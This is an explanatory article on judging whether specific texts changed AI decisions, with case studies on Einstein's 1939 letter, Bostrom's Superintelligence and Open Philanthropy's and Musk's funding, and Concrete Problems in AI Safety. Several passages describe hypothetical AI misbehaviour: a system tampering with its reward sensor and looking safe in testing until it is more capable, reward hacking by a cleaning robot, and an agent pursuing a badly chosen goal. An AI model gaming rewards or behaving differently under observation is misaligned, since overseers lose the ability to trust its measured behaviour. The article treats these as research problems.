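# Documented cases of specific texts changing decisions about AI development

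## What would show that a text changed a decision?

Much of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) has taken place in documents written to change decisions, including books, technical papers, open letters, government-commissioned reports, and scenarios of the near future. The best known include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training, and the scenario *AI 2027*. People often credit such texts with changing what donors, AI laboratories and governments did.

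Showing that a text changed a decision is much harder than showing that the text came first. When an institution does something an author wanted some months after the author's text appears, the author usually gets the credit, but the institution might have done the same thing without the text.

The match between a text and a later decision might be coincidence, since many people publish recommendations about AI and some, especially the vague ones, will fit what is later decided. The text and the decision may also have a common cause, such as an earlier event or group of people that produced both. Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, illustrates this with mittens and snow blowers, whose monthly sales rise and fall together in the northern United States because winter drives both. Similarly, a startling new AI model could alarm an essayist and a minister in the same week,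 prompting both the essay and the decision.

Sometimes the person who wrote the text also made the decision. A researcher who publishes a plan for testing models and then runs a laboratory's testing programme would probably have run it much the same way without publishing. Officials also like to cite a respectable source for a policy they have already settled on, so a citation may have been added after the decision.

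To rule these explanations out, an investigator has to judge what the decision-maker would have decided, and when, if nobody had written the text. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. But as the political scientist Dowding notes, evidence for any causal hypothesis about a single case involves claims about counterfactuals, so an investigator who doesn't state them relies on them anyway. A text can originate a decision that would not otherwise have happened, or accelerate one that would have come later. Acceleration is the more modest claim, though a year's difference can matter a good deal in a fast-moving field.

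### Direct, conceptual and political use

Readers can use a text in several ways, and some of these leave much better records than others. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) drew on long experience with the US government to set out seven ways of thinking about the use of research. Later writers tend to use fewer categories. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* describes direct or "instrumental" use, in which findings support a specific decision, such as which programme to adopt. In conceptual use, research changes how leaders understand a problem. In political use, decision-makers use research to promote a position they already hold.

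Conaway, in *Research for policy's sake*, discusses a 1977 article by Weiss, which argued that officials use research more to orient themselves to a problem than to find a solution. Conaway thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than direct use. It is also hard to prove, because an official who read a book in 2015 and backed a bill in 2023 may not remember where the worry came from, and no memo will record it. Political use produces plenty of citations without changing the mind of the person citing the research. Such a citation may still win over a wavering colleague and so change a vote.

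### Process tracing

Political scientists can study single cases like these through process tracing. The investigator lists the steps that should link cause and outcome, then looks for evidence of each one. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, suggests asking who should have told what to whom, when, and with what effect, if the explanation were true. For example, someone might pass a text to an official, who reads it or hears a summary and changes their view, and that change then alters what the institution does. Each step may leave traces in letters, minutes or successive drafts.

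Van Evera judges the value of a trace by whether the prediction it tests is certain and unique. A prediction is certain if the theory fails when the prediction fails, and unique if no other theory makes it.

A hoop test has high certainty and low uniqueness. For example, if the accused was not in the state on the day of the murder, they are innocent, but being in the state proves very little. The obvious hoop test for a text is whether it existed before the decision.

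Passing a smoking-gun test comes close to proving that a text changed a decision, but failing one does little to weaken the claim. A decision-maker's own record of being moved by the text would pass. So could a distinctive phrase, number or list that appears in both the text and the decision. The more arbitrary the shared detail, the better the evidence. An odd number found in both documents is much stronger evidence than a common worry about safety, which counts for almost nothing, though one person may have drafted both documents.

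Evidence that could settle the question either way, like a bank's security film of a robber's face, is rare. Most evidence is what Van Evera calls a straw in the wind, which makes a claim somewhat more or less likely without settling it. Mahoney, another political scientist, points out that a hoop or smoking-gun test also becomes a straw in the wind whenever there is real doubt about it. Van Evera's example of a straw in the wind is a bellicose meeting that Kaiser Wilhelm II held with his military leaders in December 1912. Some historians took it as proof that the German elite was plotting a major war. Critics answered that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean. A politician's praise for a book is open to the same objection, because politicians praise many books.

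### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the logic exact. In its odds form, with H for the hypothesis that the text changed the decision and E for a piece of evidence, it reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last term is the prior odds, the odds before seeing the evidence. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the new odds.

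In an invented example, a minister announces an AI testing institute four months after an essay proposed one. An investigator who knows only this puts the odds that the essay mattered at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Then a former aide testifies that the minister changed the plan after reading the essay. The investigator estimates that such testimony would surface 30% of the time if the essay mattered and 5% of the time if it did not. The testimony is therefore six times as likely if the essay mattered, a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying the original odds by 6 gives 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

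If no aide had come forward, the ratio would have been 70/95 and the probability would have fallen only to about 20%. Testimony is a smoking-gun test because its presence raises the probability much more than its absence lowers it. In a hoop test, absence matters more. Suppose the minister's office would certainly have had a copy if the essay mattered, and would have had one 80% of the time anyway. Finding the copy raises the probability from 25% to just 29%, but proof that nobody there ever saw the essay would disprove the claim.

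The weight of the testimony depends on who gives it as well as what it says. If the aide is an old friend of the essayist, the testimony might be only one and a half times as likely if the essay mattered as if it didn't, which would bring the odds to 1 to 2. The result also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 9 ends at 2 to 3 after hearing the original, disinterested aide, which is still below even odds.

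Bennett acknowledges that researchers seldom have good grounds for their priors, and recommends trying several to see whether the conclusion holds. He also warns that evidence consistent with an explanation can make it less likely, if a rival explanation fits the same evidence better. Few people calculate odds for every document in a case, and the figures would often be guesses. It is still useful to ask how surprising each item would be if the text had made no difference.

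### The Einstein–Szilard letter

Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Franklin Roosevelt is a good case to practise on because the archives are open and the popular account is told so confidently. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) summarises that account, in which Einstein wrote a letter and Roosevelt created the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

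Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, helped to draft the letter, which was dated 2 August. German chemists had recently discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, and Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The letter warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. Its opening, reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". Almost any response would fit that wording, so it can't provide a textual match.

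War broke out in Europe before Einstein's letter reached the White House. Alexander Sachs, an economist and informal adviser to Roosevelt, brought it on 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Sachs read from his own cover letter and briefed the president on Einstein's main points. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but he came round at a second meeting over breakfast the next day. The letter passes the hoop test because its argument reached Roosevelt before he acted. But he heard the argument largely from Sachs, and it took a second meeting to convince him, so Sachs deserves some of the credit.

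Roosevelt's reply is strong evidence that Einstein's letter had an effect. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, dated 19 October, he thanked Einstein for the letter and its enclosure and wrote, "I found this data of such import that I have convened a Board". He named a specific action and gave his reason for it within days of the event, which sets the reply apart from the flattering notes presidents send to famous people. The board, the Advisory Committee on Uranium, first met on 21 October. Sachs and Szilard attended, and a memorandum by Szilard apparently guided the discussion.

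The government might have acted without Einstein's letter. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own history of the project, available on Atomic Archive, dates the first official contact to March 1939, months before the letter. George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet Navy representatives, who expressed interest and asked to be kept informed. Wellerstein adds that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and thinks something like the committee might have started without Einstein. The letter does look like one cause of the committee forming when it did, but whether it started federal interest or only sped it up remains open.

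The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that the letter led to the bomb. The committee's first funding, in February 1940, was $6,000. According to the Smyth Report, by November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. A scientific review in May 1941 predicted no bomb before 1945, and a second in July did not promise any immediate applications.

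Days after the discouraging July review, Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, received a draft report from a group of British scientists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, who were studying whether a bomb was feasible. The scientists estimated that ten kilograms of sufficiently pure uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb light enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, treats this as the turning point in the American effort. On 9 October Bush presented the British findings to Roosevelt without waiting for a third American review, and Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development.

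Other developments also pushed the United States towards a bomb. Two leading American physicists had already asked for that third review because of new measurements on uranium-235. The reviewers never saw the MAUD report, yet they reached a similar if more cautious conclusion on 6 November. A month later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. An American bomb programme might well have followed without the MAUD report, so it is safer to say that the report sped up the programme than that it caused it. Even so, the time gained was probably decisive for the war. Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if matters had stayed as they were in early 1941.

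Historians still disagree about the letter's importance because they disagree about whether the early committee was a necessary step. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the letter undoubtedly vital, citing the committee and its later expansion. In the committee's favour, the first $6,000 bought graphite for Fermi's group at Columbia, whose measurements in spring 1940 made a chain reaction look more achievable. But by early 1941 the committee had failed to convince the people in charge that a bomb was worth trying to build.

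Wellerstein also explains how the popular version spread. After the war, the government slipped Einstein's letter into many early copies of its official history. Because Einstein was a well-known pacifist, his name helped justify the weapon. The letter had a real influence in 1939, but its political use after 1945 has made that influence seem greater than it was.

### Questions and grades

The same questions apply to any text about AI.

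- Did the text come first? The date to compare is when deliberation began, which may be long before the announcement.
- Did the decision-maker read it, or hear its argument from someone who had?
- Is there testimony or a textual match, and does the witness gain anything from the story?
- What would have happened anyway, given the plans, events and other texts already in play?

The answers yield one of four grades of evidence for the claim that the text changed the decision.

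| Grade | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Strong | The text came first and reached the decision-maker, and testimony or a textual match ties it to the decision in a way that rival explanations cannot easily account for |
| Moderate | Testimony or a match exists, but the witness has an interest, or a common cause could have produced the same evidence |
| Weak | The text came first and could have reached the decision-maker, but the remaining evidence is circumstantial |
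| None shown | No record connects the text to the decision, or the claim fails a hoop test |

Each grade applies to a text's effect on a particular decision. Einstein's letter is graded "strong" for the uranium committee and "weak" for the Manhattan Project. The grade rates the evidence in the records, regardless of how much the decision mattered, so the letter is graded "strong" for a committee that had $6,000 to spend. "None shown" can mean that the claim failed a hoop test, which refutes it, or that no records were found, which may only mean that the relevant emails are still private, as they often are when a company made the decision recently.

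## Did Bostrom's Superintelligence lead donors to fund work on AI risk?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would far outdo humans at almost every kind of thinking, in July 2014. According to the Oxford Martin School (2014), its central worry is that the fate of humans would depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of many animal species now depends on humans. Humans do have the advantage of making the first move.

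Bostrom thought AI might advance very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The result could be a powerful agent (a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal) whose goal doesn't match what people want. In one of his examples, a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. It could do this even if it understood its makers, simply by using every resource it can reach to pursue the goal they gave it.

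Two large donors took up AI risk within two years of the book's publication. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research in January 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, made AI risk a major priority in May 2016. Open Philanthropy is the better case to study because the man who led its decision wrote about AI risk before, during and after his change of mind.

### Karnofsky's early doubts

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. GiveWell later began looking for less conventional causes together with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In August 2014 they named this joint work the Open Philanthropy Project. It has since become a separate organisation, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

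Karnofsky (2016) gives the fullest account of the decision in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who followed the work of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He could see the basic logic, that very powerful AI seemed possible in principle and nothing guaranteed that its goals would suit people. But he felt unqualified to judge the details, so he looked at who else accepted the argument and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He concluded that the experts probably had good objections they weren't bothering to state.

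Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, to donors. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* made three main objections. The most relevant here concerned the difference between an agent and a tool. Both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given their data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays its answer and leaves the decision to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one, and nothing would lead it to trick a driver into taking that route. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to consist of tools, as nearly all existing software did, and thought tools were much safer. He thought MIRI had simply assumed that advanced AI would consist of agents.

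He also objected to MIRI's plan. Even if MIRI built an all-powerful agent with a formal proof of its safety, and a hundred brilliant experts checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He criticised MIRI for its thin record of achievement, and for losing $118,803 to theft in a year when its budget was $541,080. He again raised the lack of expert support, because he thought a well-argued case for MIRI's claims ought to have won more impressive endorsements if the claims were as important as MIRI believed.

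Two years before Bostrom's book came out, Karnofsky publicly criticized MIRI, but he already considered reducing extinction risks a relatively promising cause and planned to investigate it. He also said that better endorsements from credible people might change his mind about MIRI.

### What was under way before the book

Karnofsky's doubts began to weaken in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues had no particular argument against MIRI's concerns, but either weren't interested in them or feared that showing interest would make them look unserious. That October he discussed strategy with MIRI's staff and asked who on the team was doing what (Open Philanthropy, 2013).

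In January 2014 GiveWell started a "shallow investigation", a brief study to help decide whether a cause deserves more attention. Its staff already knew the arguments for worrying about AI and wanted to learn why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with those arguments. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of that investigation, lists interviews between February and April with three senior professors, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook. According to the notes from Open Philanthropy (2014), there had been little serious discussion of the risks among AI researchers.

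That June, Alexander Berger, a colleague of Karnofsky's, reported on the wider search in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014). He ranked AI third among the possible causes, after biosecurity and research on cooling the climate artificially, and guessed that it would receive less money than the other two. His instinct was to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who were not worried. But he had not seen any credible researcher publish a rigorous case for that lack of concern, so he thought the area might be worth funding.

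Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he found the cause substantially more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify work even if it had a low chance of success. He was trying to learn whether researchers had good reason to believe nothing needed doing yet, or were neglecting something useful. He guessed they were neglecting it, and wrote, "if so I hope to make this cause a priority".

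A reader's comment on the GiveWell blog's copy of the post, *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (GiveWell, 2014), is dated 26 June. The book went on sale in Britain a week later, on 3 July, and in America in September, according to a message sent to a mailing list that month (BillK, *Superintelligence*, 2014). The book therefore fails the hoop test for having started Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk, since the investigation was five months old and Karnofsky already hoped to fund the work.

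Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release, possibly before he wrote the note, but it is unlikely to have inspired his hopes because he remembers finding little in it that MIRI hadn't already argued. The book could still have affected the outcome of the investigation, because in June 2014 Karnofsky had a guess and was looking for evidence that would confirm or overturn it.

### Why the reception mattered to him

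Karnofsky thought Bostrom's message was very similar to MIRI's, but that Bostrom had argued it more clearly and carefully. MIRI had not had much success with the message, and Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*. He was greatly surprised when they did not. He calls the book's publication and reception the "most dramatic update" to his thinking about the missing experts.

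Several things surprised him. Public figures praised the book. Russell agreed in print that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match human values. Friends in machine learning told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could not have been withholding a well-considered reply. The critics he read did not convince him. He also did not see any of the researchers use his own argument about tools and agents, which he had thought was the most likely explanation for their silence.

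An example with invented numbers shows why a book's reception could be stronger evidence than years of silence. Suppose Karnofsky had thought it 75% likely, or odds of 3:1, that experts had a strong rebuttal. Few of them had read MIRI's work, so they would probably have said nothing either way, and their silence was very weak evidence. A much-discussed book from Oxford University Press gives anyone with a strong rebuttal a reason to publish it. Suppose the chance of hearing no good rebuttal was 10% if one existed and 80% if none did. Hearing none would then cut the odds that one existed from 3:1 to 3:8, a probability of about 27%.

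This reasoning assumes that no good rebuttal came, but critics did reply. Scientists and writers debated the book on the website Edge.org under the title "The Myth of AI". The EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)* lists a January 2015 response to a critique by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

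GiveWell's staff read the Edge debate and found the sceptics largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell that many sceptics had attacked a weak version of the argument, in which machines become conscious and turn hostile, and had ignored the version in which a machine faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. They may well have been right, but this means the decisive evidence was partly Karnofsky's own opinion of the critics. Someone who found Davis or Ng persuasive could have become more sceptical after seeing the same reception.

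Russell's support is also weaker evidence of the book's influence than it appears, because he already held his view before the debate about the book. GiveWell had interviewed him in February 2014, and Berger's post in June named him among those who thought there was important work to do. The debate gave Russell an occasion to state his view publicly, which mattered to Karnofsky, who had wanted endorsements on the record.

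### Was the cause the text or the reaction to it?

Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* and expected it to fail. He changed his mind because it succeeded with other people, not because he had read it closely and found it convincing. The book could still have changed his mind indirectly, through its effect on those people. Whether it did depends on whether they would have reacted the same way without it.

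There is some reason to think this particular book mattered. MIRI had made similar arguments for years to little effect. In October 2013 James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, a popular book about the same danger, but Karnofsky does not mention it in his long account of how he changed his mind. Bostrom held a position at Oxford, published with a university press, and wrote more carefully than most people who had raised the subject. He could plausibly reach researchers who would never have read a MIRI paper.

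Bostrom was also lucky in his timing. Money and talent were pouring into AI by 2014, and Berger noted before the book went on sale that the topic was attracting attention from highly credentialed people. This growing interest probably accounted for some of the reception that impressed Karnofsky, and it might have helped another serious book or article if Bostrom had written nothing.

Karnofsky's testimony therefore supports the claim that experts' responses to the book's argument helped to persuade him, but it contradicts the claim that Bostrom's arguments themselves persuaded Open Philanthropy.

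### The Puerto Rico conference

GiveWell's staff heard that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit in Boston, was planning a conference on the risks of AI. They paused their investigation until after the conference, except for keeping up with Bostrom's book and the response to it. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended the conference for GiveWell in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

An open letter after the conference called for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and many prominent researchers signed it. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* of March 2015 described the conference as a "major update". Staff now thought it fairly clear that a wide range of experts saw real risks in AI, and they believed that useful research on those risks could begin.

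The letter was broad, and Karnofsky did not take it as an endorsement of Bostrom. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) says it was unclear whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI. It describes such support as a reason to take the problem more seriously, but says a lack of support would also be concerning, because it would suggest that the people best placed to examine the problem were not examining it.

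This reasoning is a little too convenient, because it counts a signature in favour of the cause whatever the signatory believed. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what experts believed, but they do count against Karnofsky's original theory that the experts had studied the argument and found it unconvincing.

The March 2015 update weakens the case for crediting the book with the decision. Staff attributed the change they reported to the conference. They mentioned *Superintelligence* only as an example of the arguments they had wanted experts to assess, and did not report that its reception had changed anyone's mind. They also still ranked AI below biosecurity, tied for second with several other causes, including geomagnetic storms.

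The book may have helped bring about the conference itself, but FLI's founders had other reasons to hold one. One founder, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, was already debating AI risk with Karnofsky in 2011. Bostrom's success may have made it easier to bring established researchers to Puerto Rico, but this is a guess.

The reaction to the book had just convinced Karnofsky that the problem was real, but he looked for causes that other donors neglected. When Musk announced his $10 million gift to FLI soon after the conference, Karnofsky began to wonder whether the book's reception, the open letter and Musk's money had attracted enough attention to make his own help unnecessary.

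About 300 applicants to FLI's first grant competition asked for a total of nearly $100 million, roughly ten times what Musk had given, which suggested that there was still room for more funding. Open Philanthropy studied the competition and decided to co-fund it. Karnofsky later wrote that it would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff, rather than a panel of experts, had had to choose the winners. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FLI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, to map the researchers, funders and institutions in the field.

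### The other causes Karnofsky lists

Progress in AI undermined Karnofsky's tool objection. He learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Deep learning systems are hard to interpret, so a tool might not be able to explain its reasoning to a user as he had imagined. Reinforcement learning seemed to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. In 2012 he had thought both problems unlikely. Excitement about the new methods changed his mind, and AI laboratories would have produced that excitement without Bostrom's book.

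During 2015, Karnofsky also came to expect powerful AI sooner. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he introduced the term "transformative AI" for systems that bring about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and called that view moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

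Bostrom contributed to this estimate through a separate survey with Vincent Müller, in which they asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The researchers' median date for a 10% chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky found this the most useful survey available, but suspected that most people had answered off the cuff. He relied much more on long technical discussions with three friends in the field, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample.

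Karnofsky wrote that if he had not believed in a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but not such a high priority. So the decision to take up AI risk at all depended on his view of the experts, which the book's reception helped to change, while its high priority in 2016 depended on how soon he thought transformative AI might arrive, a view he credits mainly to conversations with his friends.

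Karnofsky had also grown closer to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and took AI risk seriously earlier than most people. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before joining Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky considers his changing social circle a relatively minor factor.

An outsider might give more weight to the influence of people around Karnofsky. Beckstead, Amodei and Tuna had all commented on a draft of the 2012 post, so people close to the eventual decision had been discussing the subject for years. Karnofsky would have kept hearing these arguments at home and at work even if *Superintelligence* had never been published.

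The causes also reinforced one another, so nobody can divide the credit precisely between them. Once Karnofsky decided that effective altruists had been right about AI before most experts had considered it, he trusted their judgement more in general, which made him more willing to accept their other arguments about AI. He also thought that MIRI had become a better organisation since 2012.

### The case Karnofsky made in 2016

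In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in a blog post that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. The post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has the same title as the earlier investigation. He argued for the cause on the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to all its work. He was committing senior staff time more than money because he saw few projects ready for funding.

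The first was importance. He thought even a 10% chance of change on the scale of the industrial revolution made AI more important than any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had explored. He expected most of the effects to be good, but worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse the technology, and that a highly capable system might cause a global catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall because people would take precautions, but the stakes were high enough for the risk to matter.

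On neglectedness, he pointed out that AI research as a whole was large and well funded, while only a few organisations worked on reducing the risks. In 2015 GiveWell had put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

Tractability, meaning whether money could achieve anything, was harder to show for a technology that might be a century away. Karnofsky gave examples of problems that researchers could start on at once. A system that learns by earning rewards might find that the surest way to earn them is to tamper with the sensor that reports them. It could look safe in testing and do this only once it had become more capable. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new technical paper on such problems. He thought that funding early research would build a community of experts who could help later, even if the research itself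 proved useless.

He also listed his reservations. Open Philanthropy's closest advisers and its friends in effective altruism might form an "echo chamber". Talk of risk might produce alarmist news stories and premature regulation. AI companies might deal with the problems on their own, catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent, and planning for such a distant technology might be futile.

To guard against the echo chamber, staff made a particular effort to find critics. They asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few well-known researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. These conversations suggest that Open Philanthropy could have learned what it needed about expert opinion without the book. But the conversations were not independent of the book's influence, because by 2016 many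 of the researchers would have heard about Bostrom's argument or seen the open letter.

Little in the announcement suggests Bostrom's influence in particular, and none of its text matches the book closely enough to prove it. Karnofsky preferred "transformative AI" to "superintelligence" because he wanted a term that also covered systems with narrower abilities, and he treated both misuse and accidents as main concerns. He mentioned *Superintelligence* as an example of work on strategy. His worry about badly specified goals appears in the book, but Yudkowsky and Russell had it too.

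### Where the money went

By September 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Of this, $5.5 million went to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, also supported the centre.

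The programme grew over the following year. Dewey, by then the officer in charge, described it in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). Open Philanthropy had made another large grant, to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, and was funding the Future of Humanity Institute. It had also supported MIRI, which Karnofsky had told donors not to fund five years earlier, and formed a partnership with the AI laboratory OpenAI. It planned fellowships for doctoral students. In later years it also paid for policy research, including work at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank.

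Dewey also said that he had not seen many other funders enter the field in the past year. If *Superintelligence* had persuaded wealthy readers in general to fund this work, more funders should have appeared by 2017. The claim that the book influenced donors rests on very few people.

### How far to trust Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky wrote his account in 2016, two years after the book came out, and he simplified the story somewhat. His other writings from that year emphasize other factors. In the May announcement, he said that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been about tractability. That post gives little indication that the book's reception had been so important. His shorter September summary for Open Philanthropy lists the reception as one of several influences, along with getting to know the AI community and hearing reports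 from Puerto Rico.

The versions can be reconciled, because in June 2014 he wanted to know whether experts had good reason to think early work was pointless, a question about both expertise and tractability. Still, he gave different accounts of his change of mind in May and September, so an investigator with only one of the documents would weigh the causes differently.

Karnofsky had no obvious reason to flatter Bostrom, and crediting the book meant admitting that he had misjudged how experts would respond to it. But a funder who changes course in response to evidence looks better than one who gradually comes to agree with his friends, and Karnofsky may have sincerely believed the more flattering story. He openly acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that his views had changed through "gradual interrelated evolutions".

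The best support for his testimony is his 2012 post, in which he wrote that endorsements could change his mind. The book did not exist yet, so he could not have shaped that statement to fit it. Two years later the endorsements came, and he became more favourable. Other causes are possible, but this sequence makes the mechanism he describes much more believable.

The last step is how Karnofsky's opinion affected Open Philanthropy's decision. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave individual leaders a large say in which causes it chose, and Karnofsky wrote that his shift from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in its decision to take up work on AI risk. This does not explain what convinced Moskovitz and Tuna, who provided the money.

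There is moderate evidence that *Superintelligence* changed Open Philanthropy's decision about funding work on AI risk. Karnofsky's testimony is specific and fits what he had said in advance. But he was already hoping to fund the work before the book went on sale, and the conference, the advance of deep learning and his friends in the field were also moving him toward funding it. The book probably accelerated the decision. Without it, he would still have had an open investigation and well-informed advisers who took the risk seriously, and he would probably have reached a similar conclusion later, though it is unclear how much later.

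### Elon Musk's gift

Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014, a month before its American release. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprinted two of his messages. In one he called the book worth reading and AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

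Musk had read the book before he posted the warning, according to *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014). By October he was calling for governments to regulate AI, and said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. Three months later he gave FLI the $10 million.

Musk read *Superintelligence*, sounded alarmed, and paid for research within six months, which makes his case look simpler than Open Philanthropy's. But neither message mentions a donation, so his recommendation of the book doesn't show that it led him to give.

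Musk had other sources of worry about AI. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk* (2014) noted that he had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build AI with human-level abilities, and had voiced concerns since then. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported that he had also recommended Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. His existing fear of AI could have led him both to recommend Bostrom's book and to give money to people working on the problem.

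The conference is a more immediate explanation for the timing and recipient of Musk's gift. He gave to the organisation that had just held it, for the kind of research its open letter had called for. The evidence that *Superintelligence* led to the gift is weak. It would be much stronger if an email or a witness showed that he cited the book when he agreed to give.

The two donations are also linked, because Musk provided most of the money for the grant competition through which Open Philanthropy entered the field. If the book led Musk to donate, it also influenced Open Philanthropy indirectly, through his donation. Karnofsky's account of the book's reception does not mention this indirect influence.

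The claim that the book also helped bring about OpenAI is more disputed. By May 2016 Musk was putting his effort and significant funding into OpenAI, then a nonprofit, whose backers had committed $1 billion. The link to Bostrom again depends on Musk having read and praised the book, but that does not explain why he chose to help start a laboratory. A reader who took the danger seriously might decide to build advanced AI carefully, or might want nobody to build it. Musk was also only one of several founders. The evidence for the book's role in OpenAI's founding is therefore even weaker than the evidence for its role in his gift.

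## Did Concrete Problems in AI Safety set the research agendas of AI laboratories?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016) described how AI systems could cause harm by accident and set out five problems that they thought machine learning researchers could start work on at once. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were also the friends whose technical advice shaped Karnofsky's view of when transformative AI might arrive.

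The paper became a standard reference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a practical guide from 2021, calls it a "landmark paper" and goes through each of its five problems. But the list may only describe what laboratories were going to work on anyway.

### The five problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

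Two of the problems arise when the designer gives the system the wrong objective function, the formal measure that it tries to maximise. The first is negative side effects. If a robot earns points only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase in its path whenever that is quicker. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office holds too many breakable things to list. The second is reward hacking, in which the robot finds a way to score without doing the job. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns points for using bleach, because cleaning normally requires it, can pour the bleach down the drain.

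Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when the designer knows the right goal but can't practically check often whether the system is meeting it. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. People don't want it to ask about every object it picks up, so it has to learn a lot from a few answers.

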